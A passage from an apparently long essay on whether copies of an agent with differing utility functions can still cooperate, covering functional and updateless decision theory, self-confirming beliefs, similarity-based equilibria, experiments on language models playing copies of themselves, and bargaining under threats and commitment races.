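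CLR seems to reach the opposite conclusion about numbers, saying that the gains from this kind of cooperation don't come from having many participants, because each new participant also claims a share of everyone's attention. This is true when the participants serve one another's separate aims. If a thousand agents divide their effort equally among a thousand aims, each aim gets one agent's worth of effort, the same as if each agent had pursued only its own. Effort toward a shared good isn't divided this way because it benefits every participant, and CLR lists shared priorities among the sources of gain.

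Forethought's calculation also assumes that people respond to how much they get for their money. Someone who always spends a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods won't spend more when others match their contributions. People today often behave this way. They rarely give a much larger share of their income to charity after learning that it achieves more than they thought.

Even people who respond may prefer a smaller group. In one of Forethought's examples, a billion of the world's ten billion people are nationalists for the same country. They value a unit of private spending at 1, a unit of national benefit at 0.01 and a unit of the universally shared good at 0.0001. If all ten billion people fund the universal good, each unit a nationalist gives up brings ten billion units of that good, which the nationalist values at a million. If the nationalists coordinate only with each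 other, each unit brings a billion units of national benefit, which they value at ten million. The universal plan is far better for them than private spending, but it isn't in the core, because they do ten times better by leaving. If the other nine billion continue without them, those people still gain enormously, with a tenth less of the shared good.

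## Do copies with different utility functions still decide alike?

Two identical calculators give the same answer if both divide 507 by 13, but not if one of them divides 520 by 13. Similarly, two copies facing the standard prisoner's dilemma can each expect the other to reach the same conclusion, because they reason in the same way about the same problem. If one copy wants forest and the other wants farmland, they may still reason in the same way, but their different goals may lead them to different answers, so their shared way of reasoning is not enough reason to expect them to choose alike.

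### Trading places

A game is symmetric if it stays the same when the players trade places and take their utilities with them. With two players, both must have the same options, and

u₁(x, y) = u₂(y, x)

for any options x and y, where the first letter in each bracket is copy 1's choice and the second is copy 2's. In words, copy 1 gets as much from choosing x against y as copy 2 would get from choosing x against y. The standard dilemma passes this test, since either copy gets 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone.

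Copies with quite different goals can still face a symmetric game, because a payoff of 5 could stand for forest for one copy and farmland for the other. The unit and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, so we should also count a game as symmetric if multiplying one copy's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them makes it so. But copies with the same indexical goal face an asymmetric game if one has much more to give than the other. A mismatch in payoffs or options therefore matters more than a difference in goals.

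But symmetric payoffs don't guarantee that copies will make the same choice. Each copy usually knows something the other doesn't, even if it's only which of the two it is, and this could affect what it chooses.

### The guard and the inmate

Under functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs. Two exact copies with the same information run the same procedure on the same input, so they cooperate under the theory. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a case where the copies' inputs differ. Someone clones a deterministic agent, makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each its own role. They then play this game without communicating, with the inmate's payoff listed first.

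| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Under the formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the guard considers what would happen if the procedure gave a different output for the input "you are the guard". The inmate's act depends on the output for "you are the inmate". The procedure can give different outputs for the two inputs without contradiction, so the guard treats the inmate's act as fixed. Defecting then gives the guard 6 instead of 4 if the inmate cooperates, and 0 instead of −4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect.

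According to the essay, the formula has the agent suppose a direct change in its own output, cut off from whatever normally produces that output. We learn nothing about the weather by turning a barometer's needle by hand. Similarly, the guard learns nothing about the inmate from the supposed change, even if both outputs come from some shared computation and one would normally be a sign of the other. The guard learns nothing about that computation either.

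The result is different if the agent chooses a policy for both roles at once. If each role is equally likely, an updateless agent compares the averages in the last column.

| Policy | As inmate | As guard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Defect only as guard | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Defect only as inmate | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

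It cooperates in both roles, and would do so for any chance of being the inmate between 20% and 80%.

The essay's author first took this as a reason to prefer updateless decision theory to functional decision theory. A commenter then pointed out, citing a footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, that functional decision theory can also select a policy instead of an act, which solves the problem. The author agreed, but was a little disappointed that the paper's main formula didn't select policies. Wei Dai had found a very similar fault in an early version of updateless decision theory, and the same change removed it. The example therefore counts against one formulation of functional decision theory but not against its central idea.

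The guard always gets 1 more than the inmate would in the same position, so subtracting 1 from the guard's payoffs makes the game symmetric. The difference in payoffs therefore doesn't cause the problem, and the original formula would fail in the same way if the copies learned only that they were "player 1" and "player 2". To cooperate in either role, an evidential decision theorist needs the same 5/7 chance of matching as in the standard dilemma, and only has to ask whether a job title makes a match less likely.

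Choosing a policy works here because both copies average over the two roles either might have had, and so rank the policies alike. Suppose instead that one copy has always wanted forest and the other has always wanted farmland. The first copy's favourite policy is for forest-lovers to defect and farmland-lovers to cooperate, and the second's is the reverse. If each follows its own favourite policy, both defect. Choosing policies instead of acts is enough when copies differ only in role, but copies with different values also need a shared standard for ranking the policies.

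### One game with two sets of labels

Suppose two exact copies each say "heads" or "tails", and each gets 1 unit if they say the same word. They always win, because whatever leads one to say "heads" leads the other to say it too. Now suppose each gets the unit only if they say different words. Their best option is to each toss a coin, which gives them an even chance of winning. If their source of randomness is also copied, they always lose.

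Game theorists would normally call these the same game, because swapping the names of one player's two options turns the matching game into the other one. Strangers who choose at random win half the time in both. But the names matter for copies, because copies who both choose the option with the same name win the matching game and lose the other, even though both games pass the symmetry test.

The copies would win the second version if they could tell themselves apart, because player 1 could say "heads" and player 2 could say "tails". But copies that can act on their player numbers in this game could also do so in a prisoner's dilemma, where they might then not make the same choice. Letting them talk helps only if something random differs between them, since otherwise each would receive the same message it sent.

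Language models show a similar pattern. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that they were playing another instance of the same model, in single games without communication. On their scale, 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst joint outcome. Most models scored above 0 when the instances had to choose the same option, but several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 when the instances had to choose different options, because both tended to pick the same one. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal to break the tie. The two large commercial models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both kinds of game, though it is less clear how.

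The relabelling problem makes it hard to say what "the same choice" means for copies with different options. Suppose the guard cooperates by pressing a left-hand button and the inmate by pressing a right-hand one. If they expect to press the same button, each expects exactly one of them to cooperate and prefers to be the one who defects. So the guard presses right and the inmate presses left. Both defect, and they were wrong to expect a match. Here it seems obvious that we should pair the buttons by what they do. But if one copy is choosing how many trees to plant and the other is choosing which fields to drain, there may be several plausible ways to pair their options.

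*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality to asymmetric games without pairing options. Fourny assumes that the players are rational, predict each other correctly in every possible world, don't randomise, and are never indifferent between two outcomes. We then strike out every outcome that gives a player less than it could guarantee itself, and repeat this with the outcomes that remain. In the guard and inmate game, defecting guarantees the inmate −1 and the guard 0. A lone cooperator gets less than that, so we strike out both outcomes with one defector. Cooperating now guarantees the inmate 3 and the guard 4, so we strike out mutual defection too, leaving only mutual cooperation.

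Fourny proves that any outcome this procedure selects is unique and Pareto optimal, but the procedure sometimes selects nothing. Suppose two copies want to build something together, at a northern or a southern site. If both go north, copy 1 gets 4 and copy 2 gets 3, and if both go south, the payoffs are reversed. If each goes to its own favourite site, both get 2, and if each goes to the other's favourite, both get 1. A copy can guarantee itself 2 by going to its own favourite, so the procedure first eliminates the outcome worth 1 each. A copy can then guarantee itself 3 by going to the other's favourite, so the procedure eliminates the outcome worth 2 each, leaving only the two joint projects. Now each copy can guarantee itself 4 by going to its own favourite, so the procedure eliminates both projects, because each gives one copy only 3. The procedure works for the guard and inmate because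 only one outcome is better for both than mutual defection, whereas the builders also have to settle which of them gains more.

### Sharing a way of deciding without sharing values

Oesterheld believes that agents with very different values can still think alike about whether to cooperate. He imagines an agent who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering, in a world where little of it is left. It can do either 1 more unit of good by its own standards or 100 units by those of distant agents who also value things like art and science. A distant agent who cares about art and interesting things has already made her own world about as interesting as it can be, but has neglected its wars, loneliness and suffering animals. She could relieve some of that suffering while giving up little of what she values.

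The two agents would help each other in quite different ways, one by founding a happy society and the other by rescuing animals. But both can follow the same rule, which is to serve other agents' goals whenever this helps those goals much more than it hurts one's own. Their choices are the same, in a clear enough sense, if both follow the rule or both ignore it.

Different values can also make cooperation easier to justify, because each agent may be able to help the other a lot while giving up little. Suppose that, by its own standards, each agent loses 1 unit by helping and gains 100 from the other's help. An evidential decision theorist should then help if doing so raises its probability that the other will help by more than one percentage point. The standard dilemma requires a much stronger correlation, so these agents could think quite differently and still have reason to cooperate.

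The weak point of Oesterheld's argument is the assumption that values don't affect the reasoning. An agent that would give a lot and receive little has a motive to find fault with the rule that the other agent lacks. Even if both accept the rule in general, they may disagree about what counts as "much more". The argument is most convincing when both sides gain a lot, because then neither has much reason to quibble.

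### Beliefs that make themselves true

Armstrong offers a way to test claims about how two agents' choices are related. He uses "linking" for any restriction on their possible joint decisions, such as "we will choose alike" or "we will choose differently." A linking is self-confirming if both agents' believing it leads them to decisions that make it true.

In the prisoner's dilemma, copies that believe they will choose alike compare 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection. They both cooperate, which makes their belief true. Copies that believe they will choose differently expect 0 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so they both defect, which makes their belief false. The test also works for the guard's and inmate's buttons. Acting on the belief "we will press the same button" makes it false, while acting on "both of us will cooperate or neither will" makes it true, so we don't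 have to decide which buttons count as the same.

His example with non-identical agents adapts the coupon game. As before, a machine creates one agent if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and each agent may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The agents are devoted to the same cause, so if they will decide alike, they should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. Now each agent also has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, and the coupon is worth 5 pence more to an agent that likes it.

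If both kinds of agent assume that they will choose alike, both buy below about 66.7 pence and neither buys above about 71.7 pence. At these prices, the assumption proves correct despite their different tastes. Between the two prices, it can fail. At 68 pence, an agent with no interest in the colour declines because they expect buying to cost the cause 2 pence on average. An agent who likes the colour buys because they gain more than that from having the coupon, so the two choose differently if the machine has created one of each.

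The agents therefore can't assume in this range that they will act alike. According to Armstrong, neither then buys, so they do act alike, but only as long as they don't assume they will when they decide.

So copies that want slightly different things can still cooperate, as long as the differences don't change what each would do if it expected the other to do the same. In the example, trouble begins at prices where the copies' different tastes lead them to different choices. Armstrong doesn't consider cases where the agents' decisions are only probably linked, and he assumes that the agents have already agreed how to divide their gains.

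Another difficulty is that incompatible beliefs can each confirm themselves. Armstrong notes that causal decision theory can itself be seen as accepting a linking, in which the other agent does the best it can as if the decisions were independent. Two copies who believe this both defect, which confirms the belief. The test can rule out a belief such as "we will choose differently", but it doesn't determine which of the surviving beliefs two copies should adopt. Under *anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong's proposal, agents look for linkings that let them cooperate and adopt these with anyone who would do the same.

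### Programs that see only how alike they are

Howard's program MIRROR cooperates only with an exact copy of its own text. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies a less strict arrangement, in which two people each submit a program to play on their behalf. Each program receives a single number measuring how different the two programs are, and then chooses.

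In the simplest example, two programs each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each program has a threshold and cooperates if its measured difference from the other program is no larger than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the first program cooperates a quarter of the time and the second half the time.

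If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate, and neither person can gain by changing theirs. If one person lowers their threshold by 0.1, their program defects 20% of the time, which gains them 0.2 units on average. But the other program then receives a larger difference as input and defects 10% of the time, which loses the first person 0.3 units. Even a causal decision theorist would leave the threshold alone, because changing it would change the other program's input. As with MIRROR, though, this reason applies to someone designing the programs, not to a copy that already exists.

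Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that the approach can work when the players' payoffs aren't symmetric. If an outcome gives each player at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff, then some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. Different utility functions are therefore no obstacle in principle, but the theorem allows very lopsided outcomes and relies on a measure tailored to each outcome.

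A second theorem is more selective, though it applies only to symmetric games in which each player's action contributes separately to the payoffs. The measure must treat the players alike and show the smallest differences between copies, and large differences must reveal little. Under these conditions, any equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs unless another equilibrium is better for both. The proof works because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's program. A guard can't so easily copy an inmate's program if the two have different things to do, so the theorem doesn't single out an equal split for copies in different positions.

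The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, in a more complicated dilemma where mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. They first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against random opponents. Then they let two separately trained networks take turns adjusting to each other. In 26 of 28 runs the pair settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. In 26 runs without the first stage, the average was −5.26, so the networks essentially defected. The paired networks were not copies, since they started from different random values. This suggests that rough likeness can be enough. But cooperation was nearly complete after the first stage and partly broke down once the networks began adjusting to each other.

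### Language models that think they are playing themselves

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had language models play a twenty-round game. In each round, both players received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. A player therefore lost 0.2 points for each point contributed, while the other player gained 0.8. If both contributed everything, each ended the round with 16 points instead of 10.

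GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The experimenters told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent" in half the games and, falsely, that it was playing itself in the other half. They also instructed each model to put collective welfare first, to put its own payoff first, or just to follow the rules. They ran 100 games for each combination of instructions and opponent description. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when told it was playing itself.

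| Instructions to both players | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | −2.25 | −0.44 | −1.10 | −2.83 |
| Neutral | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Selfish | 2.98 | 3.25 | 1.96 | 2.64 |
| Collective, reworded | −0.47 | −0.26 | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| Neutral, reworded | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.17 | −0.40 |
| Selfish, reworded | 0.15 | 0.53 | −0.47 | −0.63 |

In the first three rows, selfish models contributed more when they thought they were facing themselves, as the argument from correlation predicts. The fall among collective models is harder to explain. A model that cares about the total should contribute everything whoever it is playing, because each point contributed becomes 1.6. Long and Teplica suggest these models may have become wary of defection.

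The remaining rows come from a second study, in which the experimenters reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasons and no longer repeated the opponent's name every round. Most of the effect disappeared. Because the effect depended so much on presentation, it is weak evidence that the models were following consistent reasoning about copies.

The experimenters also gave the two players different goals, which is closer to the case of copies that want different things. When GPT-4o had the collective instruction and Sonnet 4 the selfish one, GPT-4o contributed 2.04 points less if it believed it was playing against itself, while Sonnet 4 contributed 3.85 points more. With the reworded instructions, the same belief slightly lowered both contributions. But neither model knew its opponent's goal, so each may have assumed that its supposed copy shared its own.

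In a third study, four instances of one model actually played together, all with the same instructions. With the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing with copies of itself, whereas it had contributed less before. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 also contributed more, while Llama 4 contributed less. All three studies ran for twenty rounds, so a model could also have cooperated to get the others to cooperate in later rounds.

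A model might cooperate with its copies because it regards them as itself or because it expects them to choose as it does. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, separated these motives in a study of seven models and over 200,000 decisions. When a partner's choices would match theirs, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. If that holds generally, their cooperation depends on a shared way of deciding, which copies with different goals could still have.

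In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a single-round dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and told them that the other agent's decision-making was anywhere from 0% to 100% similar to theirs. Most of the models were inexpensive and had little time to reason. With no mention of similarity, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

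That range is about right, though the exact figure depends on what "80% similar" means. If it means the chance that the two choices match, the figure for an evidential decision theorist is 75%, as in Howard's tournament. If it means the chance that the other agent's choice is linked to one's own, with an unlinked agent doing whatever it would have done anyway, the figure is 50%. Kundu and colleagues build an equilibrium concept on the second reading, in which a shared plan is stable if no player would gain by departing from it, given the chance that the others depart in the same way. They define it only for symmetric games, where "in the same way" has a clear meaning.

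Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, often with the causal theorist's argument that it had no control over the other agent. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but not at all above that. In their written reasoning, the models that did cooperate appealed heavily to their own payoffs and hardly ever to the total for both agents, so they don't seem to have adopted the other agent's goals.

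These models were also not very careful about what counts as similarity. When the experimenters said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated about as readily as before. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally cooperated at scores of 60% or more, including the highest scores, where it had stopped cooperating before. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly discounted such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. In another test, the experimenters measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions. The answers differed so much that the models then defected almost every time, earning 1.02 points each on average. But when the models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they rated it much higher and earned 1.62 points.

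Agents can also infer similarity from what others do, without being given a score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out a theory of agents that use their own plans to predict how others will act in a new situation. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, report that agents built on large AI models consistently settle on cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan this way. Each agent treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a partner who has behaved similarly will cooperate too.

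Copies with different goals would find it harder to recognise that they decide alike. A copy that wants forest would see a copy that wants farmland clear land that the first would have planted with trees, even if both follow the same rule about when to help each other. To recognise the similarity, the first copy would have to work out how it would act if it wanted farmland, and compare that with what it sees.

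## When do different utility functions leave no deal that every copy accepts?

Two copies may recognise that they decide alike even though one wants forest and the other wants farmland. Suppose each can count on the other to keep to a plan if it does the same. This makes a good plan easier to trust, but there may still be no plan that is better for both copies than acting alone.

### Nothing to trade

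Copies can be certain to act alike and still have no deal that benefits them both. Suppose two copies each have ten hectares. Every hectare of forest is worth 1 unit to copy 1, and every hectare of farmland is worth 1 unit to copy 2, however much of either there already is. If each uses its own land for its own goal, both get 10. Any hectare that one copy gains is a hectare the other loses, and if each gives the other three hectares, both still get 10.

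Compensating one copy with land shifts the loss to the other, and a lottery over the land raises one copy's expected share by as much as it lowers the other's. With better information, the copies would only confirm that there is no deal.

Whether two copies with linear utilities can both gain from a deal depends on the exchange rate between their goals. Suppose copy 1 can provide a units for copy 2 by giving up one unit of its own, and copy 2 can provide b units for copy 1 per unit it gives up. If copy 1 gives up x and copy 2 gives up y, copy 1 gains when by > x and copy 2 gains when ax > y. Both can gain only if ab > 1. In the ten-hectare example, a and b are both 1, so no deal benefits both copies. If each copy's land were twice as good for the other's goal as for its own, a and b would be 2, and exchanging all their land would give each copy 20 units.

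Diminishing returns make a deal more likely. Treutlein points out that if an agent has a smooth range of options and has so far served only its own goal, it can start helping others while giving up almost nothing. He credits this idea to Robin Hanson. But the amount an agent gives up by helping further can rise so steeply that the agents stop trading almost at once.

Copies can also gain by agreeing to share the land before they know who will hold it, whereas a known winner would have no reason to agree. Suppose each copy has an equal chance of getting all twenty hectares. With linear utilities, agreeing to split the land equally gains them nothing, because each expects a utility of 10 either way. If each copy's utility is the square root of its hectares, the gamble is worth 2.24 to each and a certain ten hectares is worth 3.16, so both gain by agreeing. A deal is possible even if only one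 copy is averse to risk. That copy values the gamble the same as a certain five hectares, so guaranteeing it any amount between five and ten benefits both. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario with deals of this kind, in which risk-tolerant people insure risk-averse ones and major powers agree to share resources while unsure who might dominate.

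### When mutual cooperation costs one copy

In the next game both copies can gain, but not through mutual cooperation. Copy 1's payoff comes first.

| | Copy 2 cooperates | Copy 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 cooperates** | 4, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Copy 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting dominates for both copies, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Copy 1 also prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but copy 2 doesn't, because it gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect.

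Correlation between their choices therefore gives only copy 1 a reason to cooperate. Copy 2 gets at most 1 by cooperating and at least 2 by defecting, so it should defect however closely the choices are linked. If copy 1 knows copy 2's payoffs, it should expect this and defect too, which leaves each copy with 2.

A lottery restores a deal that both copies accept. If both cooperate with probability 0.6 and only copy 1 cooperates with probability 0.4, copy 1 expects 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and copy 2 expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. Any probability of mutual cooperation between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves both better off than mutual defection. The copies don't need a coin that both can see, since copy 1 always cooperates and only copy 2 has to randomise. But copy 2 has to commit itself before the draw, because if the draw selects cooperation, copy 2 gets 1 and would rather defect, whether or not it expects copy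 1 to defect as well.

The copies also have to choose the same lottery. Two different lotteries would give each copy an expected 2.5. In one, copy 1 always cooperates and copy 2 cooperates with probability 5/8. In the other, a shared fair coin decides which copy defects alone. If copy 1 follows the coin while copy 2 independently cooperates with probability 5/8, copy 1 expects about 3.19 and copy 2 about 1.63, which is less than copy 2 would get without a deal. Treutlein expects such mismatches to be rare in practice, partly because one way of reaching the outcome will often stand out.

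Side payments would also work if the copies can transfer units after the game. Mutual cooperation yields 5 units in total and mutual defection yields 4, so both copies gain if they cooperate and copy 1 pays copy 2 between 1 and 2 units. Payments can work even when no lottery does. If copy 2 gets only 3 for defecting alone, for example, no lottery benefits both copies, because copy 1 gains only if the probability of mutual cooperation is above one half, and copy 2 only if it is below one half. A payment of 1.5 units after mutual cooperation would still give each of them 2.5.

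Better information doesn't help, since both copies already know the whole table. A shared ancestor that thought it equally likely to become either copy would have valued mutual cooperation at 2.5 and mutual defection at 2, so it would have bound both to cooperate. Copy 2 would then get 1, less than with no commitment. The lottery with a probability of 0.6 is also worth 2.5 to the ancestor, so the ancestor could have protected copy 2 without lowering its own expected utility.

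### Not knowing what the others want

So far each copy has known the other's goal. Treutlein also models a large number of agents who know their own values but are unsure about everyone else's. Suppose there are n agents of two kinds, those who want forest anywhere and those who want farmland anywhere. Let b be the probability, in one agent's view, that any given other agent is of the other kind. Let G be what its goal gains when an agent of the other kind adopts a proposed compromise, and L what its goal loses when an agent of its own kind does. The compromise benefits the agent's goal if

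(n − 1)bG > L + (n − 1)(1 − b)L.

The L standing alone is the agent's own sacrifice. The last term is the expected sacrifice by others of its kind, who now spend less on the goal they share with it. If n is large, the agent's own sacrifice hardly matters and the condition becomes bG > (1 − b)L, or b > L/(L + G). If G = 3 and L = 1, b must be above 1/4.

Both kinds of agent have to pass this test. If everyone knows that 90% of agents want forest, b is 90% for those who want farmland and 10% for those who want forest. The agents who want farmland would then accept the compromise, but those who want forest would refuse it.

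Doubts about how others decide have a similar effect. An agent that wants forest may suspect that agents that want farmland are less likely than its own kind to reason from correlation. It should then expect less from them, as if there were fewer of them.

The agents may still agree on a smaller exchange. In Treutlein's examples, each agent divides a fixed amount of resources between the two goals, and the two kinds of agent are equally common overall. But agents may take their own values as evidence that others share them, so b can be below one half for both kinds. The table shows how much each kind gains under the Nash bargaining solution, compared with serving only its own goal.

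| Belief in the other kind (b) | Square-root utility | Logarithmic utility, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic utility, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With square-root utilities, the gain falls roughly with the square of b. It is √(1 + (b/(1 − b))²) − 1, or about b²/2 when b is small. Treutlein credits Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease". As b falls, an agent expects less help from the other kind and also gives it less. For example, suppose an agent must give up x²/2 of its own utility to raise another agent's by x, and the other agent exists with probability q. In the best exchange, each gives up q²/2 to raise the other's utility by q. Each expects to receive q × q, for a net gain of q²/2. This gain is half a unit at q = 1 and an eighth at q = 0.5.

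With logarithmic utilities, the gain falls more slowly, especially when resources are plentiful. An agent with a billion units loses only about 0.5% of its goal's utility by giving up a tenth of them, while that tenth gives the other goal most of the utility it could get from all of them. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", in which achieving the gains from trade matters far more than getting a larger share of them.

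Even agents who want to be fair may choose rules that leave out some kinds of agent. CLR notes that some values are more common, better known or easier to serve than others. It imagines Straightforwardists, whose priorities most other agents share, and Complicatedists, whose priorities few share. A Straightforwardist may adopt a crude rule of doing whatever helps many kinds of agent, and assume that everyone else will adopt it too. But the rule appeals to the Straightforwardist partly because it favours Straightforwardists. A Complicatedist may be tempted instead by a rule that gives special protection to neglected values. CLR calls this mistake "superrationalizing": the agent thinks it is following one rule but is actually guided by another. If enough agents make the mistake, some kinds of agent may lose from the compromise, even though everyone meant it to benefit them.

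Better information is the most direct fix, because an agent that knows who wants what can direct its help and expect help in return. The agent may also learn that there is nothing to trade, for example if everyone wants forest. Side payments are hard to design when the agents' wants are unknown, and a lottery doesn't make agents of the other kind any more common.

Committing before learning one's own kind doesn't reliably help either. In the case where 90% of copies want forest, an agent that didn't yet know its kind, and counted units of the two goals equally, would do best with a plan in which only the copies that want farmland help the others. Those copies would reject the plan once they knew their kind, because they would get nothing back.

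### What happens if there is no deal

Whether a deal benefits both copies depends on what they would get without it, and they can disagree about that too. The obvious candidate for the no-deal outcome is the Nash equilibrium. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* extends Nash's bargaining theory to cases where the parties can make threats. Each party first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, and they then settle on the Nash bargaining solution measured from the payoffs they would get if both threats were carried out. The threat point is a pair of threats where neither party could get a better bargain by changing only its own.

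Treutlein gives an example that amounts to a prisoner's dilemma in which copy 2 has an additional option of harming copy 1.

| | Copy 2 cooperates | Copy 2 defects | Copy 2 harms copy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Copy 1 defects** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each copy 3, and a bargain with that outcome as its threat point gives each copy 4. But copy 2 does better by threatening to harm copy 1. Carrying out the threat would leave copy 1 with −3 and copy 2 with 2, and a bargain with this threat point gives 2.5 to copy 1 and 4.75 to copy 2. Under that bargain, both copies cooperate a quarter of the time, and only copy 2 defects the rest of the time. Copy 1 gets less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining, even though copy 2 never carries out the threat.

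Correlation between choices doesn't rule this out. Treutlein proves that such a bargain is still a dependency equilibrium, because copy 1 may believe that refusing is evidence that copy 2 will harm it. But he doubts that threats should matter to agents who never communicate, and thinks rational agents can reasonably refuse to give in to coercion.

Copy 2 would also lose a unit by harming copy 1 instead of defecting, so it would need some way to commit itself to doing so. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) provide a firmer foundation for Nash's solution and extend the reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where they consider enforcing threats much less problematic than in Nash's original setting. Copies that choose once and never meet are closer to the original setting.

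Side payments can make the problem worse. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* examines a related rule for two parties who can pay each other. Suppose one party gains an option that it doesn't care about but the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the rule, the first party can demand $500 for not using it, so everyone has a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting others. The rule depends on assuming that more options never make a party worse off. Diffractor rejects this, citing the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car can't swerve does well, because a sensible opponent will swerve instead.

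Diffractor suggests using a fallback in which each party does what is best for it given what the other does. In the table above, this is mutual defection, so each copy would get 4. Other games have several such fallbacks, and the parties may disagree about which to use. A commenter objected that an agent can choose a whole policy, including what to do if bargaining fails, so it might really carry out a threat. The commenter proposed basing the fallback on what happens when negotiations break down, but conceded that this is hard to observe if negotiations never break down.

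A lottery can replace the disputed fallback. In *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008), a fair draw selects one player to choose the outcome if the two fail to agree. That player may not leave the other worse off than its own payoff requires. In the table above, copy 1 would choose the outcome worth 5 to itself and 2 to copy 2, and copy 2 would choose the reverse. Each would expect 3.5 from the draw, and with that as the fallback, the Nash bargaining solution again gives each copy 4. The option of harming copy 1 no longer matters, because copy 2 wouldn't choose it. But someone has to enforce the draw, and a copy that has much more to contribute might reject an equal chance of choosing the outcome.

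### Racing to commit

If a threat works only when the party making it is bound to carry it out, each party has a reason to bind itself first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who choose purely by consequences threaten others who might give in, and give in to threats that others are already committed to. In Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, and if both do so at once they crash. An agent counts as first if it commits before it learns of the other's commitment, even if it doesn't commit earlier by the clock, so it may benefit from committing before it has thought carefully.

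Such a clash can happen even when both sides mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punish bullying. One regards any demand for more than the Nash solution gives as bullying, and the other any demand for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives. When they meet years later, their commitments lead to all-out war.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk) gives an example in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it conflicts with the other's, but may fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more.

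Correlation gives copies some protection. Suppose each copy can commit to demanding 60 units out of 100. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If neither does, they get 50 each, and if both do, they fight and get nothing. Let p be the chance that the other copy makes the same choice as the first, whichever choice that is. Committing yields 60(1 − p) units on average and holding back yields 50p + 40(1 − p), so an evidential decision theorist should hold back if p is above 2/7, or about 29%. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for cooperating in the standard dilemma. But this result applies to copies in matching positions. If one can commit earlier than the other, its choice may be much weaker evidence of what the other will do.

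To avoid conflict, copies need reliable information about each other's commitments as well as their goals. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a game in which one player claims resources and the other, who sees the claim only imperfectly, accepts or contests it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both players know each other's preferences perfectly, and noisier observation makes it more likely. If the game is repeated, the players can deter aggressive claims and avoid conflict provided that the claimant also sees the signal the other player received, but deterrence may be impossible if that signal is private.

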